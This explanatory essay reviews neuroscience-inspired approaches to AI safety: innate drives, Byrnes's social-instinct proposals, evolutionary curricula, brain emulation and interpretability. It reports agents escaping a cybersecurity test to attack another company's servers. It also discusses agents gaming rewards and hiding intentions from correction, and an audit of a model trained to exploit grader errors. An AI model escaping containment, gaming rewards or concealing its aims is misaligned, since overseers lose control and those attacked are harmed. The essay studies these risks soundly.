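For motives, researchers can study the brain's reward system. Many dopamine neurons fire more when an outcome is better than expected and less when it is worse. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards through trial and error, uses a similar signal called the reward prediction error:

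δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *r* is the reward, *V*(*s*) is the future reward the learner expected in its previous situation, and *V*(*s*′) is what it expects now. The factor γ, usually just below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Anyone who knew both δ and *V* could rearrange the equation to recover the reward:

*r* = δ + *V*(*s*) − γ*V*(*s*′)

Neither is easy to measure. Dopamine neurons carry a mixture of signals, and their activity changes over time and with internal states such as hunger. Any error in the estimate of *V* would also look like a reward the animal never received.

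Inverse reinforcement learning uses behaviour instead. Researchers feed in a record of what an animal or person did, and an algorithm searches for a reward function under which those choices make sense. Many reward functions fit any record. One that gives the same reward for every outcome fits all behaviour, because no choice is better than another. Researchers therefore have to add assumptions, usually that the person acts more or less rationally, and these affect the answer. For example, someone who keeps smoking may value cigarettes highly, or may want to quit but keep failing. The method also works only for fairly small problems. Mineault and colleagues think that adding recordings of dopamine signals could rule out some of the wrong answers, but say that hardly anyone has tried this.

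Even a perfect method for inferring the brain's goals would have to capture many drives, which vary with age and social setting and weaken at different rates. Water stops being rewarding once thirst is gone, but food never entirely stops being rewarding, perhaps because the body can store fat. Some researchers blame this for the rise in obesity now that very tasty food is widely available. People also acquire secondary rewards such as money, and nobody knows exactly how these develop from the innate ones.

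Songbirds are the best-understood case. A young bird memorises its tutor's song, then practises it. Its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when it sings better than expected and dip when it sings worse, so the brain is computing a reward from a learned memory. According to the Asterisk essay, these signals are strong when the bird practises alone, but the same circuits suppress them when it sings to a mate. No comparable account exists for human affection or fairness. Most reward experiments on people use gambling games and similar tasks, which reveal little about why anyone helps a stranger.

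### Cataloguing old drives

Researchers could also begin with the drives that humans share with other mammals. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) proposed dividing human values into those that are mammalian, those due to human cognition, and those due to social and cultural evolution. Researchers would compare brains across species to list the shared drives, such as parental care and play. Engineers would then build suitable drives into an AI system or simulate agents that have them.

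The roadmap develops this idea less than the others, and a list of drives falls far short of specifying a reward function. "Parental care", for example, covers a wide range of behaviour, which several quite different circuits could produce. An engineer would need to know what triggers the drive, how strongly it competes with hunger or fear, and how an animal comes to apply it to some creatures and not others.

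### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has a more detailed theory of where human goals come from. He writes about brain-like AGI, a hypothetical future AI with general intelligence that learns much as the brain does. He revised his series on it in January 2026 and described the changes in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*.

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, more than 90% of the human brain by volume, includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. He argues that it learns from scratch, so its outputs are useless early in life and become useful through experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and sends the rewards and other training signals that determine what the rest of the brain learns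 to do. A squirrel and a person have broadly similar learning machinery, but the squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, while the person's might reward high social status.

People feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, but an innate circuit can't contain the concept of a scientist. Byrnes explains this with circuits in the learning subsystem that he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular reaction of the steering subsystem, such as laughing or crying, by strengthening its connections to neurons that help with the prediction and weakening the others. A baby laughs when tickled because it detects mild danger in a safe setting. Over the years, the Assessor for laughter starts responding to more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, such as jokes.

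The evidence is suggestive. The Asterisk essay cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put most of its specific instructions there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different parts of a learning centre. But a region can have many cell types for other reasons, and the essay acknowledges that nobody has fully worked out the theory in biological or computational terms. Many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch.

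If Byrnes is right, safety researchers can ignore most of what an adult brain has learned and concentrate on a much smaller set of innate drives. Some of these, such as curiosity, are probably necessary for general intelligence, so AI developers will build them anyway. Social instincts, which he thinks underlie compassion, guilt and a sense of fairness, probably aren't necessary. His evidence is that some sociopaths are highly intelligent and can explain what is ethical, but don't feel moved to act on it. Developers would therefore have little commercial reason to include these instincts, and might instead choose a goal that is easy to measure, such as increasing a company's bank balance. This is why Byrnes wants to reverse-engineer social instincts in particular.

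He doesn't expect kindness to emerge from intelligence alone. If programmers gave MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, a reward of zero for everything, it would act at random forever and never begin to pursue justice. In rodents, researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control parenting, and others that control aggression. He also doesn't think a good upbringing would be enough. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, he points out that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes, sometimes with gruesome results.

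This work matters most if advanced AI turns out to be brain-like. The Asterisk essay says that if large language models can reach general intelligence without continuous learning or an explicit world model, the theory has little bearing on AI safety. Byrnes expects them to fall short. In January 2026, his example of a task beyond them was founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help.

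### Knowing and caring

Zador makes a related argument about present systems in *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026). He argues that a small set of wants keeps lasting control over the much larger cognitive system in a biological brain, and that AI safety should learn from this. He was responding to an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Zador thinks the agents knew they were breaking the rules but didn't care.

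He defines "knowing" and "caring" by what can be observed. A system knows that an act is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and it cares about the harm if that fact changes what it does. Byrnes sees the same gap between knowing and caring in sociopaths. The gap suggests that teaching a model more about ethics won't necessarily make it behave better.

The definition of caring is incomplete. If an agent recognised that an act was harmful and so hid it more carefully, that fact would have changed its behaviour, but not in the way anyone wanted. Durable control isn't enough either. Hunger still strongly controls people surrounded by cheap, tasty food, and it now makes many of them ill.

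### Objections and Byrnes's replies

Nobody knows how to write a circuit that detects human flourishing the way a simple innate circuit detects sugar. A brain-like AGI would form its own concepts as it learned, so programmers couldn't specify in advance where to find its concept of flourishing. Byrnes has suggested training a Thought Assessor on videos in which people have labeled moments of flourishing. The AGI would then receive a reward for thoughts that activate the Assessor. He calls this method "lousy" but gives it some chance of working after much more thought. An Assessor trained on videos might well misjudge a plan unlike anything in them.

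The human brain seems to manage with cruder cues, such as faces and voices, which draw attention to other people and their feelings. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes two rewards he would like to adapt. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend thinks well of you, and Byrnes believes it develops into pride in being honest or helpful. An AGI that relied on cues like faces and voices might fail to count some people as worthy of sympathy, or might devote resources to the welfare of teddy bears.

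Another objection is that a capable system can game any reward someone writes down. An AI rewarded for a rising bank balance could borrow money or hack the bank. Byrnes agrees, and says there is no principled line between a clever solution and a loophole. Programmers now deal with this by training an agent, watching what it does, and changing the reward if they don't like the result. He expects this approach to fail once an agent can anticipate the correction and hide its intentions. He thinks language models often follow instructions sensibly because they learned mostly by imitating human text, and doesn't think this would carry over to brain-like AGI.

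An AGI with social instincts could still be dangerous. Byrnes thinks that a powerful AGI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, since that would maximise pleasure. He hopes that Approval Reward would counteract this by making the AGI respect people's wishes. He argues that sympathy overwhelms everything else if it is too strong and does nothing if it is too weak, so some setting in between must work. That doesn't quite follow, because sympathy might do harm at every setting strong enough to matter. Byrnes concedes that the argument isn't airtight and that nobody knows the right setting.

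Human drives also include spite and status-seeking. Byrnes thinks spite works much like sympathy and approval, with the sign reversed for enemies, but that separate circuits probably produce it. Programmers could therefore try fixing the AGI's friend-or-enemy setting permanently on "friend". He admits that this might interfere with empathy, because people may understand an emotion in others partly by simulating it, and an AGI that had never felt spite might be unable to simulate it. Status-seeking looks harder to remove because, on his account, it comes from Approval Reward, the mechanism that is also supposed to produce honesty and helpfulness.

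The desire for approval may restrain people only because others can catch and shame them. A superintelligent AI might not fear this, and it could brainwash people into admiring it. Byrnes replies that people take pride in their honesty even in private, and some try to live up to the standards of a fictional character who can't approve or disapprove of anything. He concludes that such motives can survive a great imbalance of power, but only under certain conditions, which he hasn't determined.

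He has no solution to a dilemma about whether an AGI should keep learning from labels of good and bad behaviour. If it does, it will eventually meet situations where the labels no longer match what people meant. If it stops, its understanding of the world will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. He leans towards letting it keep learning, since people already live that way.

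An AGI with edited instincts, no human body and an unusual childhood would also differ from every human who has ever lived, so we couldn't infer that it was safe from the fact that many people are. Byrnes says that a proper safety argument would need a textbook that hasn't been written yet, on how instincts and experience combine to form morals. His current favourite plan is to build an AGI that takes pride in finding out the truth and telling people about it, even when they don't want to hear it. He writes that he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but that the alternatives seem worse.

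Building the brain's goals into AI may not be necessary for safety. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with motives quite alien to ours could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. On that view, human drives are one of several sources of ideas.

### The evolutionary curriculum

The roadmap's evolutionary curriculum would try to give AI agents suitable goals by retracing how animals acquired theirs. The agents would begin with movement and simple sensing in a virtual world, then combine several senses, chase prey and escape predators, cooperate with one another, and finally use tools. Mineault and colleagues want to copy the order of these tasks from evolution, but they would replace random mutation with gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, and let each generation inherit what the last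 one learned.

They hope this would prevent "alien errors", which no person or animal would make. An image classifier may call a cow on sand a camel because it relies on the background. An agent that had first learned to spot moving predators in many different settings should rely less on the background. They also expect the agents to balance goals better. Engineers usually combine goals by adding them with fixed weights, and one goal often comes to dominate. But a thirsty zebra at a waterhole full of crocodiles has to weigh thirst against danger as both change.

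The agents' knowledge would pass through a genomic bottleneck between generations. Specifying every connection in the human brain could take about 10¹⁵ bits, but the genome has only about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, each of which can carry two bits. The wiring would need roughly 170,000 times as much information as the genome can hold. Mineault and colleagues put the gap at six orders of magnitude or more, but their figures give a little over five. The genome must therefore encode general rules for wiring a brain. In an artificial version, a small network generates the weights of a much larger one, or specifies how likely different types of unit are to connect.

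"NeuroAI for AI Safety" argues that this compression favours general solutions and filters out alien errors. It may filter out some, but a bad shortcut can be very simple. "Sand means camel" takes up less space than a good description of a camel, so the bottleneck would remove it only if it hurt performance on the training tasks. The idea is also hard to reconcile with Byrnes's theory. He rejects the idea that evolution pretrained the cortex, and thinks the genome's specific instructions are mainly for the steering subsystem. If he is right, passing compressed skills between generations would copy the wrong part of what evolution did.

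To explain why a sequence of tasks should help, the roadmap imagines a search through a branching tree. At each of *N* steps, the searcher goes left or right, and only one path leads to the target. Without guidance, there are 2^*N* paths to try. If waypoints divide the route into *k* equal segments, the searcher can solve each segment separately, and the total falls to at most

*k* × 2^(*N*/*k*)

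With 20 steps, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, paths. Four waypoints divide the route into five segments of four steps, each with 2⁴ = 16 paths, so the searcher tries at most 5 × 16 = 80 paths.

This calculation assumes that someone already knows the waypoints, that the searcher can recognise each one on reaching it, and that they all lie on the path to the target. If one is on the wrong branch, the searcher will never find the target, however quickly it completes the remaining segments. We know only roughly which stages animal intelligence went through, and we don't know which of them produced the traits that would make an AI system safe.

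The main safety claim, which the authors call "AI domestication", is that AI agents that went through similar stages of evolution might share enough with us to be easier to align. They argue that dogs can live with people partly because both species are social mammals with similar circuits for emotion and social behaviour. But wolves have much the same circuits as dogs, and Byrnes's example of wolves raised in human homes shows that similar circuits aren't enough. People also favoured the tamer animals over many generations of dogs. The curriculum would need an equivalent form of selection, particularly since its stages of hunting and competition could teach agents to deceive and fight.

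Mineault and colleagues warned that going straight to abstract reasoning risked repeating the failures of early symbolic AI. By 2026, AI models had reached research-level mathematics without an evolutionary curriculum, so the curriculum is evidently not necessary for that level of ability. This result doesn't show whether the curriculum would make AI safer. To find out, researchers could train two sets of agents to the same level of skill, one with the curriculum and one without, and compare the mistakes they make in unfamiliar situations and how they treat others when cooperation is to their disadvantage.

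## Simulating brains and minds, and inspecting AI with neuroscience methods

In whole-brain emulation, researchers would try to copy an entire brain in software, including its goals, instead of inferring those goals and building them into an AI system. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave three reasons why emulating a human might be a safer route to general-purpose AI than the alternatives, but Mineault and colleagues find a flaw in each reason.

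- **Mutual understanding.** People have long experience of other people, so they should be able to reason about an emulated one, and it about them. But that experience may not carry over to a mind running at a very different speed. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation would live through almost three years in a day.
- **Inherited values.** A copy of a human should have human motives. These include aggression and the desire for power.
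- **Slower takeoff.** Emulation needs enormous investment in scanning and recording equipment, so people should see it coming and have time to prepare. But crude early simulations might help to build better ones, and progress could then be sudden.

Mineault and colleagues answer that emulations only have to be safer than other routes to general AI, not perfectly safe. That's a fair standard, but it further weakens the third reason, because slow progress in brain scanning gives warning of emulations without delaying other kinds of AI, which are already far ahead. A workshop the roadmap cites ranked emulation as potentially neuroscience's most useful contribution to AI safety, and also the least feasible.

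### Twins learned from activity and behaviour

An embodied digital twin aims to simulate an animal with fewer resources. Engineers train a network to predict the animal's next moment of brain activity and behaviour from the preceding moments, much as a language model predicts the next word. They then connect the network to a simulated body in a virtual world and train it further on situations missing from the recordings.

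The virtual rat demonstrates part of this approach. Diego Aldarondo and colleagues trained a network to move a simulated rat's body the way real rats moved. The network's internal activity resembled activity in the circuits that control movement in the real animals. Since the network was trained to imitate movements, not neural activity, the result suggests that learning to control a rat's body leads a network to solutions like the brain's. The experiment didn't test what training on brain recordings would add.

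Neural recordings are the scarcer resource. Public archives hold about 100,000 hours of neural data, but ten datasets, mostly from zebrafish and mice, account for more than 94% of the single-neuron recordings in the main archive. Researchers can record most neurons at once only in the worm *C. elegans* and in zebrafish. For other animals, they would have to combine partial recordings. This may be possible because neurons' activity overlaps. Mineault and colleagues could describe the reliable activity of the worm's roughly 300 neurons with about 30 numbers. Their estimates for the mouse run from about 10,000 to about a million, too wide a range to determine how many neurons to record.

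It is also hard to say when a twin is good enough. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg proposed that a simulation succeeds if its predicted state x̂(*t*), covering both brain and body, stays close to the real state *x*(*t*) at all later times:

‖x̂(*t*) − *x*(*t*)‖ < ε for all *t* > *T*₀

Brains may be close to chaotic, in which case even an excellent twin would fail this test. If a small starting error ε₀ grows as ε₀*e*^(λ*t*), it reaches the limit ε at time (1/λ) ln(ε/ε₀). Measuring the starting state ten times as accurately would add only (ln 10)/λ to that time.

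Mineault and colleagues therefore suggest judging digital twins the way we judge weather and climate forecasts, on exact predictions over short periods and typical patterns over long ones. In the embodied Turing test, a virtual beaver passes if observers can't tell its behaviour from a real beaver's. Aran Nayebi told The Transmitter (2025) that tests of brain models should compare internal representations as well as behaviour. That seems essential for safety, because two systems can behave alike in every test but for different reasons.

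The safety case rests on a premise that nobody has tested. Many possible systems behave intelligently, and only a few of them are safe for people. Mineault and colleagues hope that fitting brain data and controlling a body will narrow the possibilities towards the safe ones. Bayes' rule makes the condition precise. If *C* means that a system satisfies these constraints, then

P(safe | *C*) / P(unsafe | *C*) = [P(*C* | safe) / P(*C* | unsafe)] × [P(safe) / P(unsafe)]

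The constraints help only if safe systems are more likely than unsafe ones to satisfy them. They might rule out some very alien designs. But violent people also have human brains and bodies, so the constraints can't distinguish them from kind people. The roadmap says only that the premise "will need careful examination".

### Brains built up from a wiring map

To build a biophysically detailed model, researchers map every neuron and connection to make a connectome, add equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, and run the simulation. Computing power is not the main obstacle, at least with simplified neurons. Researchers have already simulated networks of about 86 billion of them, as many as in a human brain, but the connections in those networks were not mapped from a real brain.

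Electron microscopy is the standard way to map a brain's wiring. Technicians cut the brain into slices less than 100 nanometres thick and photograph them. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron through the stack, and people correct its mistakes. The fastest reported system could image a cubic millimetre in about five weeks with four microscopes. A human brain has about 1.3 million cubic millimetres, so imaging one at that rate in a decade would take about 50,000 microscopes.

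Correcting the tracing costs even more:

| Brain | Method | Estimated effort or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adult fruit fly | Electron microscopy | 33 person-years of proofreading (done) |
| Mouse | Electron microscopy | 0.3 to 1 million person-years of proofreading |
| Human | Electron microscopy | $20 to $59 trillion in total |
| Mouse | Optical microscopy with barcodes | $7 million, after $10 million for equipment |

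The human figure is extrapolated by brain volume, and its upper end equals about two years of US economic output. Proofreading would account for over 97% of the budget for a mouse.

Barcoding is meant to remove that expense. Each neuron would make its own combination of proteins, visible under an optical microscope as a colour code. Where software loses track of a thin fibre, the code would show which neuron it belongs to. Researchers would also swell the tissue in a gel to make its smallest parts visible. The $7 million figure depends on barcodes eliminating human proofreading altogether, which nobody had shown they could do. Andrew Payne, who co-wrote the roadmap, works at E11 Bio, which develops such tools. The roadmap also suggests that a human connectome could cost less than $1 billion and arrive within ten years. That requires several further improvements to work at once, so it is better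 read as a target than as a forecast.

Even a perfect connectome would leave out much of what makes a brain work. It shows which neurons connect, but usually not how strongly. It doesn't contain the rules by which connections change as an animal learns, or the chemicals that alter how whole circuits behave. Some signals bypass synapses, and glia, the brain's other cells, may matter too. Researchers published the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but they are still proposing experiments to find out how its nervous system works.

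Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. One model represents every neuron in the fly's brain as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, with connections copied from the connectome. It reproduces what happens in well-studied feeding and grooming circuits. In 2025 Stuart Berg and colleagues released a single map of the about 167,000 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord, so modellers can follow signals from the senses to the neurons that drive the muscles.

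The MICrONS consortium (2025) recorded about 75,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of a living mouse's visual cortex, then mapped the wiring of the same tissue, which held more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Modellers need this pairing of activity and wiring, but it covers only roughly a five-hundredth of the brain. The same year, a Japanese and American team including Anton Arkhipov, who also co-wrote the roadmap, simulated an entire mouse cortex with about 9 million detailed neurons on the supercomputer Fugaku. The roadmap had listed a simpler version of this simulation as a goal for the next seven years. But the team had no connectome of a whole mouse brain, so it had to fill in the wiring from coarser data. Computing has again advanced faster than measurement, and nobody yet knows whether the simulated cortex would do anything a mouse does.

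### Cognitive architectures after ARC

A third approach simulates the mind without simulating neurons. It uses a cognitive architecture, which is a formal theory of how a mind represents the world, updates its beliefs and chooses actions. Software built this way has separate modules for functions such as perception and planning, which engineers can check individually.

Researchers used to write these modules by hand, and the results rarely worked beyond small demonstrations. The roadmap proposes learning them from data instead. One model would predict people's behaviour on many tasks, a second would infer readable programs that could have produced that behaviour, and a third would run those programs efficiently. The data would come mainly from tasks on which people far outperform AI, because a large gap suggests that people have useful built-in assumptions, such as that hidden objects still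 exist.

The roadmap's leading example was ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. Language models could not match people on it in 2024. Its successor, ARC-AGI-2, was harder for AI, although *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two untrained people solved each task. The best commercial model verified by ARC Prize, which runs the tests, scored 37.6% in December 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize.

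So human assumptions no longer give people a large advantage on ARC, and the argument that AI needs a cognitive architecture to generalise this well has lost its best example. Developers can replace ARC with another task, but AI may catch up with people on that task before researchers have collected thousands of hours of human data on it.

But high scores didn't bring human-like judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. If that's right, abstract puzzles were a poor proxy for the assumptions that matter to safety. Tasks about other people's intentions would be a better proxy, but they are much harder to score.

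The case for modules that engineers can inspect still holds, and Astra's results even illustrate it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* examines an earlier version of the model playing unfamiliar games without instructions. The model wrote compact symbolic notes on each game's rules, much like the readable programs cognitive scientists hoped for. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, took this as vindication of a long campaign for symbolic models of the world, but complained that little is known about how the system works. The model's best score was 62.7% with only its visible notes, and 99.9% when it could also carry over reasoning that ARC Prize can't see. A safety inspector who read only the notes would miss whatever accounted for the difference.

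Making a system fully readable still limits its performance. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents a modular system without neural networks whose reasoning people can read in full. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, at a tiny fraction of a cent per task. The roadmap would make the system more powerful by letting its programs call large neural networks, but each call puts a black box inside the module, and someone then has to find out what happens inside it.

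### Reading single units and circuits

Interpretability research tries to show how a network reaches its answers. With that knowledge, researchers could look for deception that ordinary testing misses, or find and repair the part responsible for a fault. Neuroscientists have faced the same kind of problem for decades and have approached it in two ways.

The older approach is to study one neuron at a time. A researcher shows an animal bars at different angles, counts how often a neuron fires for each, and plots a tuning curve. The researcher can then look for the earlier neurons that feed into it. Mechanistic interpretability applies the same strategy to AI. In one study of an image classifier, researchers found units that seemed to detect curves, measured how each responded as they varied a curve's angle and bend, and traced the connections that produced these responses. Then they set the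 weights of a replacement circuit by hand, and it behaved much like the original. This is a demanding test because a wrong explanation would probably have produced a circuit that didn't work.

Language models are less tidy. Most of their units respond to several unrelated concepts, and estimates of the share that respond to only one range from 0% to 35%. Researchers now often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity *h* of many units as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a common version, the features are *f* = ReLU(*Wh* + *b*), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training minimises

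‖*h* − *Df*‖² + λ Σ|*fᵢ*|

The first term penalizes features that fail to reconstruct the activity through the matrix *D*. The second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The resulting features are usually easier to interpret than single units.

### Finding and steering directions

In the newer approach, neuroscientists study a whole population of neurons. They treat the neurons' joint activity as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and track how that point moves as an animal sees, decides or reaches for something. The counterpart in AI is representation engineering, in which researchers look for directions in a network's activity space that encode concepts.

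Take a toy network with three units. Suppose its average activity is (1, 2, 0) when it gives candid answers and (3, 1, 2) when it flatters the user. The difference is

*v* = (3, 1, 2) − (1, 2, 0) = (2, −1, 2)

This has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so dividing by 3 gives a flattery direction *u* = (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). A new state's score is the sum of its unit values, each multiplied by the matching entry of *u*. The candid average scores 0 and the flattering average 3.

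Suppose the network enters the state (4, 1, 1). The state's score is (8 − 1 + 2)/3 = 3, which suggests flattery. To steer the network away from flattery, an engineer subtracts 3*u*, which gives (2, 2, −1) and a score of 0.

The first unit alone would have been a poor measure of flattery. If a change of topic to cooking adds (1, 2, 0) to the activity, the first unit rises, but the flattery score changes by (2 − 2 + 0)/3 = 0. Because the first unit is involved in both concepts, distinguishing them requires the direction.

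Real models have thousands of units per layer, but the arithmetic is the same. Anthropic demonstrated steering with Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model that kept bringing conversations back to the Golden Gate Bridge after engineers turned up a feature for it. A successful steering test shows that a direction affects behaviour, which a high score alone does not, but the direction may also encode concepts other than the one on its label.

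### What the methods achieve on recent models

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active as the model worked out the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence of an intermediate step in the model's reasoning, but the method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

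Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), also working with Anthropic, used averages like those in the toy example to find directions for malice, sycophancy and making things up in two small open models. Steering a finished model away from a trait could make it less capable. It worked better to add the unwanted direction while training the model on bad examples and remove it afterwards. With the direction already added, the model apparently had to shift less that way itself to fit the examples.

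A test by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) came closer to a real audit. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that grades its answers, then asked four teams to find this hidden aim. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Sparse autoencoders helped, but so did searching the training data, so the test is stronger evidence for giving auditors access than for using any one method.

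In the same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar user requests. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns one direction from labelled examples. The team then gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. This result suggests that directions are already useful for monitoring a concept someone has thought to look for, but that explaining everything a model is doing, including the things nobody thought to look for, is much further off.

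People can easily overrate an intervention on a model's internals. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of a small open model and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit had mostly stopped the model from reasoning in circles. The unedited model scored 44–52% when its long-form reasoning mode was switched off. On another model that rarely had this problem, Astra's edits raised the score from 6.8% to 7.7% at most. Anyone who claims to have repaired a model by editing its internals has to compare the result with the simplest external fix.

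### How much came from neuroscience

Mineault and colleagues match the tools of the two fields, and the resemblance is close:

| Question | In a brain | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| What does one unit respond to? | Tuning curves | Varied test inputs, or inputs designed to excite the unit |
| Which connections do the work? | Connectomes | Circuit analysis |
| What do many units encode together? | Population analysis, decoders | Probes and directions |
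| Can a few components describe the activity? | Sparse coding | Sparse autoencoders |
| Does the activity cause the behaviour? | Stimulation with electrodes or light | Deleting, swapping or steering activity |

A method for inspecting AI can resemble one from neuroscience without having come from it. Sparse coding has the strongest claim to a neuroscience origin, since neuroscientists developed it to explain the visual cortex long before anyone applied it to language models. The study of curve detectors also followed the pattern of classic vision experiments. Engineers seem to have developed the technique of swapping activity between two prompts largely on their own, and it depends on a degree of control that neuroscientists have never had. The networks themselves go back to neuroscience. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) recounts that Warren McCulloch and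 Walter Pitts laid the foundation for artificial neural networks in 1943 while trying to describe the nervous system. But *The promise of NeuroAI*, a critical essay, supports Gershman's view that ideas have mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

Mineault and colleagues concede that AI researchers may already have absorbed most of what neuroscience can offer for inspecting AI. Many of its methods compensate for noisy recordings of a small fraction of neurons, a problem that artificial networks don't have. Some of its strongest methods describe how activity evolves in networks with feedback loops, but these don't transfer easily to transformers. The paper suggests trying them on newer designs that carry a state forward from step to step.

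A sceptic can also ask why AI researchers should borrow tools that haven't explained the brain. Neuroscientists have excellent data on many animals and still can't say how a monkey's brain gets it safely through the trees. The usual reply is that limited access to the brain held neuroscientists back, not their tools. In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit without noise, change any weight, and rerun the same input as often as they like.

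However, full access to a system isn't enough to understand it. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor running old video games, where they could record and disable every transistor. They found transistors that were essential for only one game, such as Donkey Kong, but these belonged to general-purpose circuits and weren't specific to that game. The analyses didn't reveal how the chip processes information. Researchers who study AI are better placed in one respect, because they can test an explanation by building the mechanism it describes, as they did with the curve detectors, or by predicting an edit's effect before making it. So far they have done this only for small pieces of large models.

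AI interpretability may end up helping neuroscience more than the reverse. Mineault and colleagues want neuroscientists to use interpretability methods on digital twins, where they could delete and swap activity in ways that are impossible in an animal. The neuroscientists would then have to repeat the most informative experiments in living brains, since a twin's inner workings may not match the animal's.
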